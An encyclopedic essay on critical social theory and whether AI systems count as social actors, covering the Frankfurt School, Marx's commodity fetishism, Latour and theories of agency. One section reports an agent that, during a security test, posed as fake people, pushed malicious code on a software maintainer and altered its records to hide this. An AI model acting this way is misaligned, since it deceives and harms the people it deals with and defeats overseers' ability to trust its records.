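# Critical Social Theory and AI Systems as Social Actors

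## What is critical social theory, and why apply it to AI?

Critical social theory is a tradition of social thought that explains how societies dominate their own members and asks how that domination could end. It begins with Karl Marx in the 1840s. Its best-known branch is the Frankfurt School, a loose succession of philosophers and social scientists around the Institute for Social Research, which opened in Frankfurt in 1923. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) notes that the name can also cover feminist, critical race and postcolonial theory, and that some writers extend it to Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida. A critical theorist who studies AI is more concerned with how a chatbot's use affects relations between people than with whether its answers are accurate. These relations include those between employers and the staff whose work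 it can do, and between a company and the customers who confide in its product.

### Traditional and critical theory

In 1937, while the Institute was in exile in the United States, its director, Max Horkheimer, drew the distinction between traditional and critical theory that gave the school its programme. In *Traditional and Critical Theory*, Horkheimer (2002) started from what most scientists mean by a theory: a set of propositions about a subject, a few basic and the rest derived, which researchers check against the facts and revise when the two conflict. He accepted this approach in physics and expected any future society to need it, but he objected to treating the facts of social life as simply given. He pointed out that human work has shaped cities, fields and woods, and that history has also shaped the senses through which people perceive them.

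An unemployment rate is a fact of this kind. An economist can measure it and predict how it will change when interest rates rise. But the rate exists only because people have organised work as something that some of them offer and others have to find. The traditional theorist takes that organisation as given and studies what happens within it, while the critical theorist studies the organisation itself, as something people made and could make differently. In a footnote, Horkheimer summarised this attitude as "it need not be so; man can change reality".

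Horkheimer thought that removing one abuse at a time was not enough, because the abuses come from the way society is organised. Nor could the critic simply borrow words like "useful" and "productive", since they belong to the social arrangement being examined. A fertiliser or a medical treatment can do some good even if the theory behind it later turns out to be wrong. Horkheimer acknowledged that critical theory has no such results to point to, and that nobody can observe the change it aims at until the change has happened.

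A critic who distrusts a whole society's vocabulary of good and bad still needs a standard for judging that society. The usual Frankfurt School answer is immanent critique, which judges a society by the standards it professes.

Three kinds of critic might challenge a firm that promises promotion on merit alone. A critic from outside may object that no firm should rank its staff, but the managers can dismiss this because they never accepted that standard. A critic from inside may discover that a manager promoted a nephew, and ask the firm to follow its own rule. An immanent critic looks at what happens when everybody does follow the rule. The managers might honestly measure merit by who takes on the urgent work that arrives at six in the evening. Parents who have to collect their children at half past five would then fall behind year after year. The rule was supposed to make careers independent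 of private circumstances, but in practice it would tie careers to them. Stricter enforcement would make this worse. To fix it, the firm would have to reorganise the working day, which would change what it means by merit.

Horkheimer wrote that the ideas the middle classes use to justify a market society, such as free exchange and the harmony of interests, become arguments against that society when they are taken seriously and followed to their conclusion. Later critics within the tradition have pointed out a weakness in this method. If domination helped shape the standards a society professes, a critic who relies on them may carry some of that domination into the critique.

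### Marx's terms, and four more

Horkheimer took his account of market society from Marx. A commodity, in Marx's sense, is anything people produce to sell. Under capitalism the capacity to work also becomes a commodity, which people sell by the hour or the month. Capital is money invested to make more money, along with the machines, buildings and software it buys. Class is a person's position in this arrangement, and the main division is between those who own the means of production and those who must sell their labour to live. Marx argued in *Capital* (1867) that owners can exploit workers without cheating them, because the work adds more value than the agreed wage costs and the owner keeps the difference. Most economists have since rejected the theory of value behind that argument, but the definitions of commodity, capital and class can be used without it.

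Class is one example of social structure, the lasting pattern of positions that determines what the people in them can do. These positions remain when the people in them change. When a tenant moves out, the next tenant faces the same landlord and much the same lease. Power is the ability to change what other people do or can do, and much of it is harmless or welcome, as when a teacher sets homework. It becomes domination when the people subject to it cannot control it or hold it to account. Domination can also occur without anyone in particular controlling it, which Marxists call impersonal domination. For example, a factory owner may want to pay workers more but be held back because competitors would then undercut the firm.

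Critical theorists explain partly through ideology why people put up with domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Raymond Geuss and Rahel Jaeggi, describes an ideology as a way of thinking that is false or distorted in some respect, helps to maintain a relation of domination, and grows out of that relation in ways its holders do not see. The belief that pay measures what a person contributes is a plausible example. It leaves out bargaining power and discourages badly paid people from complaining. Ideology differs from a lie in that people can acquire it from their own experience, without a propagandist. Anyone who has watched a diligent colleague get a raise, for instance, has some evidence that pay reflects contribution. Foucault and the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu criticized the concept of ideology and preferred to speak of forms of power that work through knowledge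 and bodily habit. Others object that the ideology critic must claim to see clearly where everyone else is confused.

### The Frankfurt School, by generation

Ideology mattered so much to the Frankfurt School because one of Marx's predictions had failed. Marx had expected industrial workers to transform capitalist society, but in Germany in the early 1930s, amid mass unemployment, many of them turned to fascism instead. Horkheimer concluded that even the workers' own situation did not guarantee that they would understand it correctly, and he and his colleagues investigated what prevented them from doing so.

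Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno saw one obstacle in what they called the culture industry. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), they argued that "mass culture" is manufactured by companies for profit, using standard methods, rather than created by the masses, and that it reconciles its audience to things as they are. This was part of a broader, more pessimistic thesis that reason becomes an instrument of domination when it is reduced to working out efficient means. Herbert Marcuse extended the analysis to post-war America. His *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) describes a society that disarms opposition by creating needs and then satisfying them, so that people come to want what the system can sell them. Readers have since questioned who is entitled to tell others that their needs are false.

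Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the second generation, thought his teachers had undermined their own argument. If domination has corrupted all reasoning, it has corrupted the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* too. He looked for a sounder standard in ordinary speech, where people who try to convince one another already assume that the better argument ought to win. Habermas died in March 2026 at 96, according to Pensky's (2026) *Jürgen Habermas*, a review of a new study of his public role.

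Axel Honneth, of the third generation, found Habermas's focus on argument too narrow. He argued that people also need recognition, the affirmation of others, to have a sound relation to themselves, and he traced social struggles to experiences of being denied it. Jaeggi's method resembles his but puts more weight on crises. She argues that a form of life, such as a kind of family or a way of organising work, is open to rational criticism, whereas many liberal philosophers consider it the business of those who live it. She judges a form of life by how well its members can learn from the problems it creates. This test can be used for a technology that millions of people adopt before anyone knows its effects, by asking whether they can notice when things go badly and change course.

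All of these writers addressed colonialism, racism and the subordination of women late or not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the earlier generations largely neglected these subjects, and much recent work in the tradition tries to correct this neglect.

### From language model to AI product

A critical theorist studying AI has to decide what to study, because the word "AI" refers to several things. One is the language model, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to turn text into probabilities for what comes next. Engineers start with a vast collection of text, most of it written by people who had no such use in mind. They split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the numbers so that the model would have given the actual next tokens a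 slightly higher probability. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet much of an assistant. It may well respond to a question with five more questions, because people often write lists of questions.

The second stage uses human judgements. Paid raters write example answers, or read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Other people choose these raters and write their guidelines. Engineers then fit a second model to the raters' choices, so that it gives higher scores to answers a rater would probably prefer, and adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Companies add other kinds of training, for instance on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check, or on written principles that another model applies in place of a rater. This stage shapes the model's manners and much of what users take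 for its character, including whether it apologises, how readily it agrees and what it declines to do.

Next the company adds instructions, which the software places ahead of the conversation and users normally do not see. These may give the model a name and a tone, rule out certain topics, or tell it to recommend the company's own services. Designers then build the interface, deciding whether the model speaks aloud, says "I", or remembers last week's conversation. Finally, the company sets a price. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists four plans for individual ChatGPT users: Free, Go, Plus and Pro.

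An AI product is all of this together, including the owner who can change any part of it. Distinguishing the product from the model matters because the same model can be used in very different products. With one set of instructions it helps a tenant understand an eviction notice, and with another it drafts such notices for a landlord at a few pence each. The numbers in the model are identical in both cases, but the products differ in who pays, who gives the instructions and who is affected, which a technical description of the model leaves out.

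### Why the question has come up now

Critical social theory is worth applying to AI partly because of the scale at which AI is used. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), an agency report from July, cited the company's own count, and by late September OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. When this one company rewrites its model's instructions or retrains the model, it can change how hundreds of millions of people get advice, practise a language or draft a complaint, and hardly any of them have a say. Under the definition given above, this is at least a candidate for domination, even if the advice is helpful.

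Researchers in this tradition have also begun to ask whether its concepts still fit. In March 2025 three German research centres invited papers for a Berlin workshop on the "critical theory of the computational". In its *Call for Papers* (2025), the Weizenbaum Institute described AI systems and "human–machine hybrids" as new actors, and asked whether ideas such as autonomy and emancipation need rewording or even replacing. This was a major question to raise, because critical theorists had always reserved those ideas for human beings. The institute offered it as a prompt for discussion and did not argue for an answer.

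The Weizenbaum Institute's *Workshop on Critical Theory of the Computational* (2025) summarises talks that take different approaches to AI. David Berry of the University of Sussex warned that mystifying AI serves the large companies that sell it. His colleague Ben Potter focused on the text AI systems produce, which he described as language without subjectivity that is still active in society. Critical theorists have assumed that whatever passes between people, in words or in things, ultimately comes from human relations and human subjects. Potter thinks they now have to extend that account to cover machine-generated language.

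## In what sense can an AI system be a social actor?

The Weizenbaum Institute described AI systems as new actors without specifying what would make them actors. Writers on the subject mean at least five different things: that people respond to the system as they would to a person, that its presence changes what happens, that it responds to social norms and intervenes on its own, that it holds power, or that it has intentions or a conscious mind. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, an experiment on whether people are polite to computers can show that they respond to a machine as they would to a person, but not whether the machine has intentions.

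### People respond to it as to a person

The slogan "computers are social actors" comes from Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, who ran a long series of experiments at Stanford in the 1990s. It is a claim about how people respond to computers, rather than about computers themselves. Their best-known experiment, published in 1994, relied on people's polite habit of judging a lesson more kindly when the teacher asks about it than when a stranger does. Students sat at a desktop computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, set a 12-question test, scored the answers and praised its own teaching. They then rated its performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports that in the original experiment, with ten students in each group, the average score was 5.6 when students gave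 their ratings on the same computer and 4.5 when they used the other one.

The experimenters had removed the obvious social triggers by giving the computer no face or voice and having it call itself "this computer" instead of "I". According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), an account of why people respond differently to chatbots, participants in these studies treated computers socially even while denying that computers deserved such treatment. Reeves and Nass argued that people evolved to react this way automatically because, for almost all of human history, anything that behaved socially was alive and usually human. If so, experience with computers should make no difference.

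Heyselaar tested that prediction by repeating the experiment in 2022 with 132 people, using the original scripts. Both groups gave an average score of 5.7. She concludes that the effect fades as a technology becomes familiar, and expects the same to happen with chatbots. Her result is also consistent with the original effect having been smaller than it looked, since a few generous raters can shift the average of a group of ten. She also mentions that people used to cloud computing may have assumed the two machines shared their data, and so been polite on both.

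Chatbots supply many of the cues that the 1994 machine lacked. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, ran three experiments with 100 people each. They instructed a language model to write like an anxious or a calm person, an extrovert or an introvert, or someone with the participant's own personality or its opposite. People felt closer to a model that shared their traits, even though they knew it was artificial. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, had looked for the same attraction in 48 people using computers with a dominant or submissive manner. This part of the research programme has therefore held up better than the politeness result.

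Knowing that the partner is a machine still matters. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that the AI's advantage appeared only when participants believed they were dealing with a human. If people's social response were as automatic as Reeves and Nass thought, the label should have made little difference. Other work also suggests a weaker effect than they claimed. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-repeat of a 2019 experiment, found that a chatbot that wrote in a conversational human voice still gave users a stronger sense of company, but that the effects were generally smaller than before.

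In everyday use, people mostly direct the system. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website from the spring of 2026. Their automated classifier labeled 72% of the conversations as led by the human, with the AI assisting. But people can direct a helper and still treat it as company, as they can with junior staff, so this finding doesn't show that users regard Claude as a mere tool.

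People apply some social rules to AI systems under some conditions. They can also apply them to a doll, which is why the other meanings of "social actor" depend on what the system does.

### It makes a difference to what happens

The French sociologist Bruno Latour developed actor-network theory with Michel Callon, John Law and others. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), his only requirement for an actor was that it make a difference to what happens. He also used the term "actant", from the study of stories, where a sword or a storm can advance the plot as much as a character can.

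One of Latour's examples is a door that visitors keep leaving open. The building's manager can put up a sign, hire a porter or fit an automatic door-closer. The door-closer does the porter's job, but a stiff one also keeps out small children and frail visitors and hinders anyone carrying furniture. A sociologist who studied only the people in the building would have trouble explaining who gets in. Latour made a similar point about speed bumps. A driver who ignores a sign asking for care near a school will slow down for a bump to protect the car's suspension. The bump does a policeman's job, but it changes the driver's reason for slowing from concern for children to concern for the car.

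Latour wanted researchers to follow how tasks pass between people and things, without assuming that only people count as actors. He did not think that things such as concrete have desires.

AI systems easily meet this standard. *AI as Social Actor* (Heimann and Hübener, 2023), which draws on Jacques Lacan's psychoanalysis rather than Latour, discusses the software that selects what appears in a social media feed. This software influences whom users come across and what they talk about, which makes it an actor by Latour's standard. But it never appears to users as a participant, and they don't address it politely, so the experiments of Nass and Reeves would detect no social response to it.

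The drawback is that a door-closer also meets this standard. Calling AI an actor in this sense is a useful reminder to examine the equipment, but it gives no reason to think AI differs from other equipment. Marxist critics also object that this approach treats owners and their machines alike.

### It responds to norms and intervenes on its own

In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) look for a position between engineers who call a thermostat an agent and philosophers who reserve the word for beings with minds like those of human adults. The philosophers' view goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who tied action to intention in the 1950s and 1960s. A wink, unlike a twitch, is an action because the person means it. On this view, agency has a single threshold, and most AI systems fall below it.

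One of Symons and Abumusab's objections is that strict thresholds for agency exclude beings most people recognise as agents. A small child or a chimpanzee may grab a toy to play with it without being able to think through the consequences. This is a good argument against requiring rationality, but a weaker one against requiring only intention, because the child does intend to get the toy.

Their practical objection is stronger. Suppose a Tesla crashes while its autopilot is on. To divide the blame between the driver and the developers, an investigator has to work out which decisions the software made and what it was able to do. Simply classifying the car as an agent or not doesn't help. On their account, agency varies in kind as well as degree. They suggest that such a car has a high level of agency on a quiet highway, less in a busy city centre, and perhaps none in its social dealings. When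 an ambulance needs to get past on a narrow street in Lisbon, for example, pedestrians may expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement, while the same move might alarm pedestrians in San Francisco. The autopilot probably lacks local drivers' knowledge of these expectations.

An investigator could do much of this work without the word "agent", just as people trace accidents to burst tyres without asking what kind of agency a tyre has. The word becomes useful when a system selects among possible responses according to the situation, because the investigator then has to ask what the system was responding to.

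To decide whether chatbots qualify, Symons and Abumusab borrow three conditions for minimal agency that Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009:

- **Individuality:** something distinguishes the system from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is a source of activity and can adjust its relation to its surroundings. A gliding bird does this with small movements, while a cloud merely drifts.
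- **Normativity:** the system regulates its activity in relation to some norm.

They argue that a chatbot meets all three in conversation. A conversation has distinguishable parties, and the chatbot adapts its replies under built-in rules, such as the 23 that DeepMind gave its Sparrow chatbot. Some evidence suggests that chatbots are also sensitive to unwritten norms. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), a study of politeness and language models, cites research by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT gave shorter and less positive answers to rude prompts.

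Barandiaran himself reached the opposite conclusion. Fourie (2026) reports in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that Barandiaran and Almendros applied the same conditions in 2025 and decided that current language models are not agents. On their stricter reading, a system must maintain its own boundary, and its norms must come from what it needs to keep existing, as a bacterium's norms come from its need for food. Users and engineers choose where to draw a chatbot's boundary, and Sparrow's rules came from DeepMind.

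The disagreement is about whether norms supplied by someone else can count. People get most of their norms from others, so it would be odd to rule such norms out altogether, but people also have something to lose when they break them. Symons and Abumusab concede that chatbots generally hold no real place in social hierarchies. A chatbot can be called an assistant without having the low pay, hopes of promotion or fear of dismissal that go with the job. Their weaker notion of agency is enough for their aim of getting AI ethicists to consider damage to relationships and institutions as well as to individuals, but it doesn't show that a chatbot is a member of society.

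### It holds power of its own

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) avoid questions about minds and make a much bigger claim about society, that some AI systems now form a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their model is the corporation. Courts and governments came to treat it as an actor, without having to believe that it had a mind, because everyone already had to bargain with it, regulate it and work around it.

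Under one proposed test, an AI system is a social actor if others organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that require a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. Examples include fraud-detection software that leads a bank to freeze an account and screening software that determines which job applicants advance. The same account distinguishes five kinds of power: economic power, power over information, power over narratives, authority that people accept as legitimate, and physical force. It considers AI strongest at present in power over information and narratives.

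Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues conclude that an AI system's authority depends on public trust in the institution using it, and that the system cannot explain itself or promise to reform when that trust collapses. For example, after the pandemic caused A-level exams, which British pupils take before university, to be cancelled in 2020, the government used an algorithm to assign grades. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools on the basis of past results. After a public outcry, the government dropped the algorithm and returned to teachers' assessments.

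This example also reveals a problem with the test. The algorithm passed it with respect to the students, who could not bypass the system, but failed it with respect to ministers, who could. This is what one would expect if the government held the power and exercised it through the algorithm. Showing that AI is a distinct centre of power would require cases in which the owner cannot easily override the system either.

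Their best argument is that organisations come to depend on these systems. Once an organisation has redesigned its procedures around a system and staff have learned to work with it, removing it can be very disruptive, which limits the owner's power. But the same is true of an old payroll system, which few people would call a fourth societal actor. The argument would be more convincing for a system that regularly made consequential decisions its owner did not want and could not correct.

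### It has intentions, or a conscious mind

The most demanding use of the term requires an inner life. Symons and Abumusab discuss three philosophers who hold versions of this view. Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that an agent must have mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that can directly cause its actions, and that such states presuppose consciousness. Philip Brey tied action to intention, rational thought and self-interested judgement. Carissa Véliz argued that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not conscious. Symons and Abumusab complain that she sometimes treats consciousness as a requirement for agency in general and sometimes only for moral agency. This matters because a dog, for example, can act without being morally to blame.

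An entity may also have intentions without being conscious. Fourie describes the philosopher Christian List's definition of an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. Firms and courts can meet this definition, although hardly anyone thinks a firm feels anything. Manuel Velasquez objected that a firm has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, since the real ones belong to its conscious members. Someone could likewise attribute an AI system's apparent aims to its engineers and users, but this is harder when the system does something that none of them asked for or expected.

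Observers can look for intentions in List's sense by checking whether a system keeps pursuing the same end but changes its methods when circumstances change. There is no comparable test for consciousness that all sides accept, but the law can proceed without one. Fourie separates moral agency from legal agency, which is the capacity to create rights and duties by one's own actions. Legislatures gave companies this capacity without settling whether companies have minds, and could in principle give it to AI systems.

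### Accounts that start from communication and culture

Some researchers doubt that agency is the right place to begin. Elena Esposito, a sociologist who follows Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, starts from the fact that people have always communicated without seeing each other's thoughts. In *Answer engines and other communication partners*, she argues that language models can take part in communication without understanding anything. They rely on the intelligence of the people who wrote the training texts and of the users who write the prompts.

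Esposito compares chatbots with search engines. A person who finds an article through Google is still communicating with its author. With a chatbot there may be no such author, because nobody had written that answer in that form, so the user communicates with the system itself. She calls this "artificial communication" and uses it to explain why chatbots invent facts. The system has to respond to every request, even when its data are inadequate, and it cannot check the answer against the world. Its behaviour also depends on training data, later adjustments and the user's prompt, which can conflict.

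Her account does without the concept of intelligence but keeps some idea of an actor. She still describes the chatbot as a "communication partner" that responds autonomously, though she denies that it is another self like the user. She shows that a system can take one side of an exchange without the abilities a human would need to do so.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that many others have produced. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product, and a library gives readers access to what strangers have learned. A language model summarises and recombines a vast amount of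 human writing. On this view, it makes sense to ask of a model, as of a library, who chooses its contents, who can use it and what it leaves out, but little sense to ask what it wants.

This conflicts with *The Digital Gorilla*. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues explicitly deny that markets are actors, because markets emerge from many people's decisions and have no clear boundary or attributable decisions of their own. They think AI systems have a clear boundary and attributable decisions. Separating the model from the product resolves part of the conflict. A language model that has only learned to continue human text does resemble a condensed library, but a product that uses it to reject job applications produces decisions that an applicant can identify and contest.

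The comparison with a library also fits less well as companies train models to complete tasks. A model that engineers have trained to get programs working has learned from the results of its attempts as well as from what people wrote. It still depends on human culture, but the comparison does not explain why it takes one action rather than another.

### One AI agent, several verdicts

An incident from 2026 shows how far the answers can diverge. It involved an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a task over many steps. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model investigated the maintainers of a software project. Fourie recounts that it created several fake identities and tried to persuade one of them to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity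 to look harmless.

| What "social actor" means | Does the agent qualify? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People respond to it as to a person | Yes, through deception | It posed as several people |
| It makes a difference | Yes | It gave the maintainer code and messages to deal with |
| It responds to norms and intervenes on its own | Yes, in a weak sense | It worked around the rules for approving code |
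| It holds power of its own | No | The maintainer could refuse and the institute could end the test |
| It has intentions | Plausibly, on List's definition | It changed its methods while pursuing the same end |
| It is conscious | Unknown | Its behaviour does not settle this |

The condition on norms is the hardest to judge. The agent's fake accounts make sense only where several people's opinions count for more than one person's, and its cover-up only where people disapprove of such attacks. In that sense, it responded to norms very well. But a con artist also responds to norms, without feeling bound by them. Symons and Abumusab's conditions do not distinguish between using a norm and accepting one, which is one reason to consider separately Habermas's stricter test of whether a speaker can answer for what it says.

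The conclusion is almost the opposite when the test is power. The A-level algorithm made no plans and deceived nobody, yet it has a better claim to be a fourth societal actor than Mythos 5 does, because thousands of students could not avoid it. Debates about whether "AI is an actor" can easily confuse the ability to scheme with the ability to control people's lives.

Esposito's account fits the messages to the maintainer, which worked as communication whether or not the model understood them. It explains less about the altered records, which were meant to hide something rather than communicate it. The comparison with cultural technologies explains where the model could have learned such tricks, because people have written a great deal about fraud. But it doesn't account for the model using those tricks on someone, which a library of books about fraud cannot do.

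None of these verdicts determines who should answer for what the agent did. The people who set up the test, the company that trained the model and the model itself all contributed in different ways. Fourie points to other recent incidents, reported by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which nobody has attributed an AI system's unauthorised actions to the company or to the developers who built the test environment.

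## Does calling an AI system an actor hide the people behind it?

When British pupils protested against their A-level grades in August 2020, some chanted abuse at the algorithm, although ministers had approved it and could drop it. Marxists see this as a common mistake, in which people credit a thing with power that other people hold, and those people escape attention. They suspect that calling AI systems "actors" encourages the mistake, and they base their case on an argument Marx made about ordinary goods.

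### Commodity fetishism

In the first chapter of *Capital*, Marx asked why a coat becomes puzzling once somebody offers it for sale. Its usefulness and the tailor's work are easy to understand. But the coat is also worth twenty yards of linen, or a sum of money, and this worth seems to belong to the coat as its weight does. Yet nobody can find it by examining the cloth, just as no chemist, Marx remarked, had ever discovered exchange value in a pearl or a diamond.

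Marx's explanation starts with how people organise their work. In a market society, tailors and weavers work separately, without agreeing beforehand how many coats and how much linen everyone will need, and learn at the market whether other people want what they have made. If there are too many tailors, the price of coats falls and some tailors have to look for another trade. Other people's needs and work caused this, but the tailor sees that coats are cheap this year. Marx called it commodity fetishism when a relation between people looks like a property of things in this way. He took the term from the word Europeans used for religions whose worshippers, as Europeans saw it, credited objects with powers of their own.

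Medieval serfs did not have this difficulty, because those who worked part of the week in the lord's fields knew who was getting their labour and how much. They were no freer than the tailor, but anyone could see that their situation came from their relationship with the lord, not from the wheat they grew.

Understanding fetishism doesn't make it go away. A tailor who has read Marx still goes hungry when coats are cheap, because the price of coats determines what the tailor can buy. Marx compared this to the discovery of the gases in air, which left the atmosphere unchanged. If he was right, choosing better words for AI systems will not by itself change anybody's position.

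The argument depends less than it might seem on Marx's disputed view that labour determines value. An economist who explains prices by supply and demand also thinks that the price of a coat depends on what other people want and can make. The economist can therefore agree with Marx that the price is a fact about a society, even though it appears on the coat's label.

Marx had written mainly about goods. In *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács argued that the same thing happens to people's abilities and relationships once almost everything is for sale, and he called this process reification. Horning's *The reified mind* quotes his starting point, that a relation between people "takes on the character of a thing" and so acquires a "phantom objectivity". A factory breaks a job into timed movements, and its managers come to treat whatever is individual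 about a worker as a source of error. Lukács thought journalism was an extreme case, because journalists sell their own experiences and convictions. People who live this way tend to watch the economy as they would the weather, although it consists of their own and other people's actions.

### A voice that says "I"

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back, and it replies, "I'd write to your landlord first." The advice may owe a lot to people who once described their own disputes on a housing forum. Its cautious tone may come from the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training and from the company, which also collects the subscription fee. The tenant is dealing with all these people but hears one voice. Just as a coat's price looks like a quality of the coat, the chatbot's helpfulness looks like a quality of the product rather than something these people produced.

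Some of the people behind an AI system's voice have reason to object to being hidden. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and sexual text for a filter OpenAI wanted for ChatGPT. Users cannot tell from a civil answer that anyone did this work. The word "I" makes it even harder to guess. A company can leave that word out, as the designers of the 1994 politeness experiment did.

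Marx's argument about fetishism applies when someone says that AI is pushing down translators' pay and leaves out the agencies that cut their rates. This habit is common even among people who pride themselves on having no illusions about machines. It is different from treating a machine as a person, since somebody who says "please" to a chatbot may know perfectly well who owns it.

Horning applies Lukács to the product itself. On this account, language models produce finished sentences for sale that seem to come from no speaker and no situation, which makes them convenient to buy. A firm that orders a thousand product descriptions from a model, for example, has no copywriter to ask what a phrase meant. Horning goes further and argues that models generate no new meanings and only allow existing ones to be enclosed and sold. That is harder to accept now that AI agents find software weaknesses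 that nobody had described to them. Training on human writing may explain how a model can do this, but the results were not already in that writing.

Berry (2025), in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, describes a case in which the people are almost invisible. Some musicians and entrepreneurs use software to produce endless variations of ambient music, then set up networks of fake listeners to play the tracks around the clock and collect small payments from services such as Spotify. Berry cites an estimate that up to a tenth of all streams in 2021 may have come from artificial listening. The people running these schemes collect the money, and other musicians get less, because streaming services generally divide a pool of revenue by number of plays. This transfer from one group of people to another looks like programs entertaining other programs, and it appears as a fact about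 tracks and play counts, much as Marx described.

In the same article, Berry describes computational systems that "actively generate" culture and asks how they interact with institutions and the economy. So a critical theorist who warns against mystifying AI can still describe it as active. The danger is in describing the software while leaving out the people who collect the payments.

### Marxists against Latour

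Latour counts anything that makes a difference to what happens as an actor, which conflicts with this whole line of argument. McCarthy, in *Objects in Motion*, defines commodity fetishism as mistaking the power of people for the power of objects. By that definition, treating Latour's speed bump as an actor is a small case of fetishism, because the council that laid it is slowing the traffic. McCarthy still wants researchers to pay attention to objects, and recommends Marx's idea of dead labour, meaning past work that remains in machines, roads and buildings. The bump is dead labour because it still slows cars years after the road crew finished it. Thinking of it this way leads back to who designed it and who had the authority to put it there. McCarthy considers private property and the state the most important institutions to examine.

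In *Artifacts have consequences, not agency* (2017), Alf Hornborg, an anthropologist at Lund University, accepts that objects affect what happens but rejects treating them as agents. He argues that researchers can expose exploitation only if they distinguish subjects from objects and sentient beings from insentient things. The distinction matters to him because, as he argues in *The Power of the Machine* (2001), industrial machinery looks productive in itself but depends on cheap labour and resources from elsewhere. Lancashire's mills, for example, depended on cotton grown by enslaved people, and crediting the steam engine with Britain's wealth leaves out their labour.

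Sentience is an awkward basis for a Marxist to use in making this distinction. Marxists say, with good reason, that companies cut wages and that competition forces them to, though neither companies nor markets are sentient. If only sentient beings could be the subjects of such sentences, Marxists would have to give up many of their own explanations. Hornborg's distinction is more useful for deciding who can suffer or deserve blame than for deciding what belongs in an explanation.

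Marxists also complain that Latour's networks are flat, because he told researchers to trace connections one at a time without assuming a larger structure above them. A researcher who did this for a chatbot would list the data centre, its cooling pumps, the investors, the supply contracts and the raters. The list would be accurate but would leave out the pressure on all of them that comes from capital, since firms have to keep turning money into more money or lose ground to firms that do. Nobody planned this pressure, and it isn't located at any one point in the network. On this view, people who overlook it see a lot of activity with no obvious source and are tempted to attribute it to the nearest object, which is why they see agency in machines.

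An essay in Monthly Review shows how treating a thing as an actor can hide the people behind it. Research had suggested that prisoners become less violent when they eat omega-3 fats, and the political theorist Jane Bennett treated this as a sign of food's power to alter human behaviour. Other scholars pointed out that the result also suggests the prisoners were malnourished, and that researchers could measure it so clearly because a prison controls what its inmates eat. The fat did make a difference, but a reader who learns only about the fat will not think to ask how the prison fed its inmates.

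Henning (2021), in *The social life of things according to Marx and Lukács*, disputes that Marxists need Latour to teach them about objects. He argues that Marx and Lukács had already described the role of things in social life, that Latour relied on a truncated reading of them, and that the newer theories treat things in a sweeping, one-dimensional way. Marx's remark in *Wage Labour and Capital* (1849) that a machine for spinning cotton becomes capital only in certain relations supports Henning's point. The same machine can be an heirloom in a cottage and a means of making profit in a mill. Asking what difference the machine makes, as Latour does, is not enough to distinguish these cases.

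In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour argued that his opponents had the order of explanation backwards. He thought researchers have to explain what they call "society" and "power", and that treating these as causes lets people skip the research. This is a fair criticism of lazy Marxism. Two hospitals may buy the same diagnostic software under the same budget pressure, and the nurses in one may learn to overrule it while the nurses in the other give up trying. "Capital" cannot explain the difference, because both hospitals face it. But it can help explain why so many hospitals bought the software in the same few years, which someone who followed the nurses around would not discover.

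### Are AI systems only tools?

Rainer Rehak of the Weizenbaum Institute reaches Hornborg's conclusion without relying on Marx. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) sets a high standard for agency, which includes an intention of one's own, an internal picture of the situation, the possibility of doing otherwise, a conscious decision and, in the end, responsibility. Rehak argues that AI systems fall short because their purposes are set by people outside them. Chatbots give varied answers only because developers built in some randomness. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer adjusts it like a tool. Calling the system an agent therefore draws attention away from the companies and authorities that deploy it for their own purposes.

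The point about randomness proves little, because a chess program that always answers the same position with the same move can still beat its programmers with moves they would never have considered. The fact that people adjust a system doesn't show that it is a tool either, since employers also correct their staff. Rehak's claim that these systems contain no internal representation of a situation is also doubtful. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on Othello moves and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the model changed its next move to fit the altered board.

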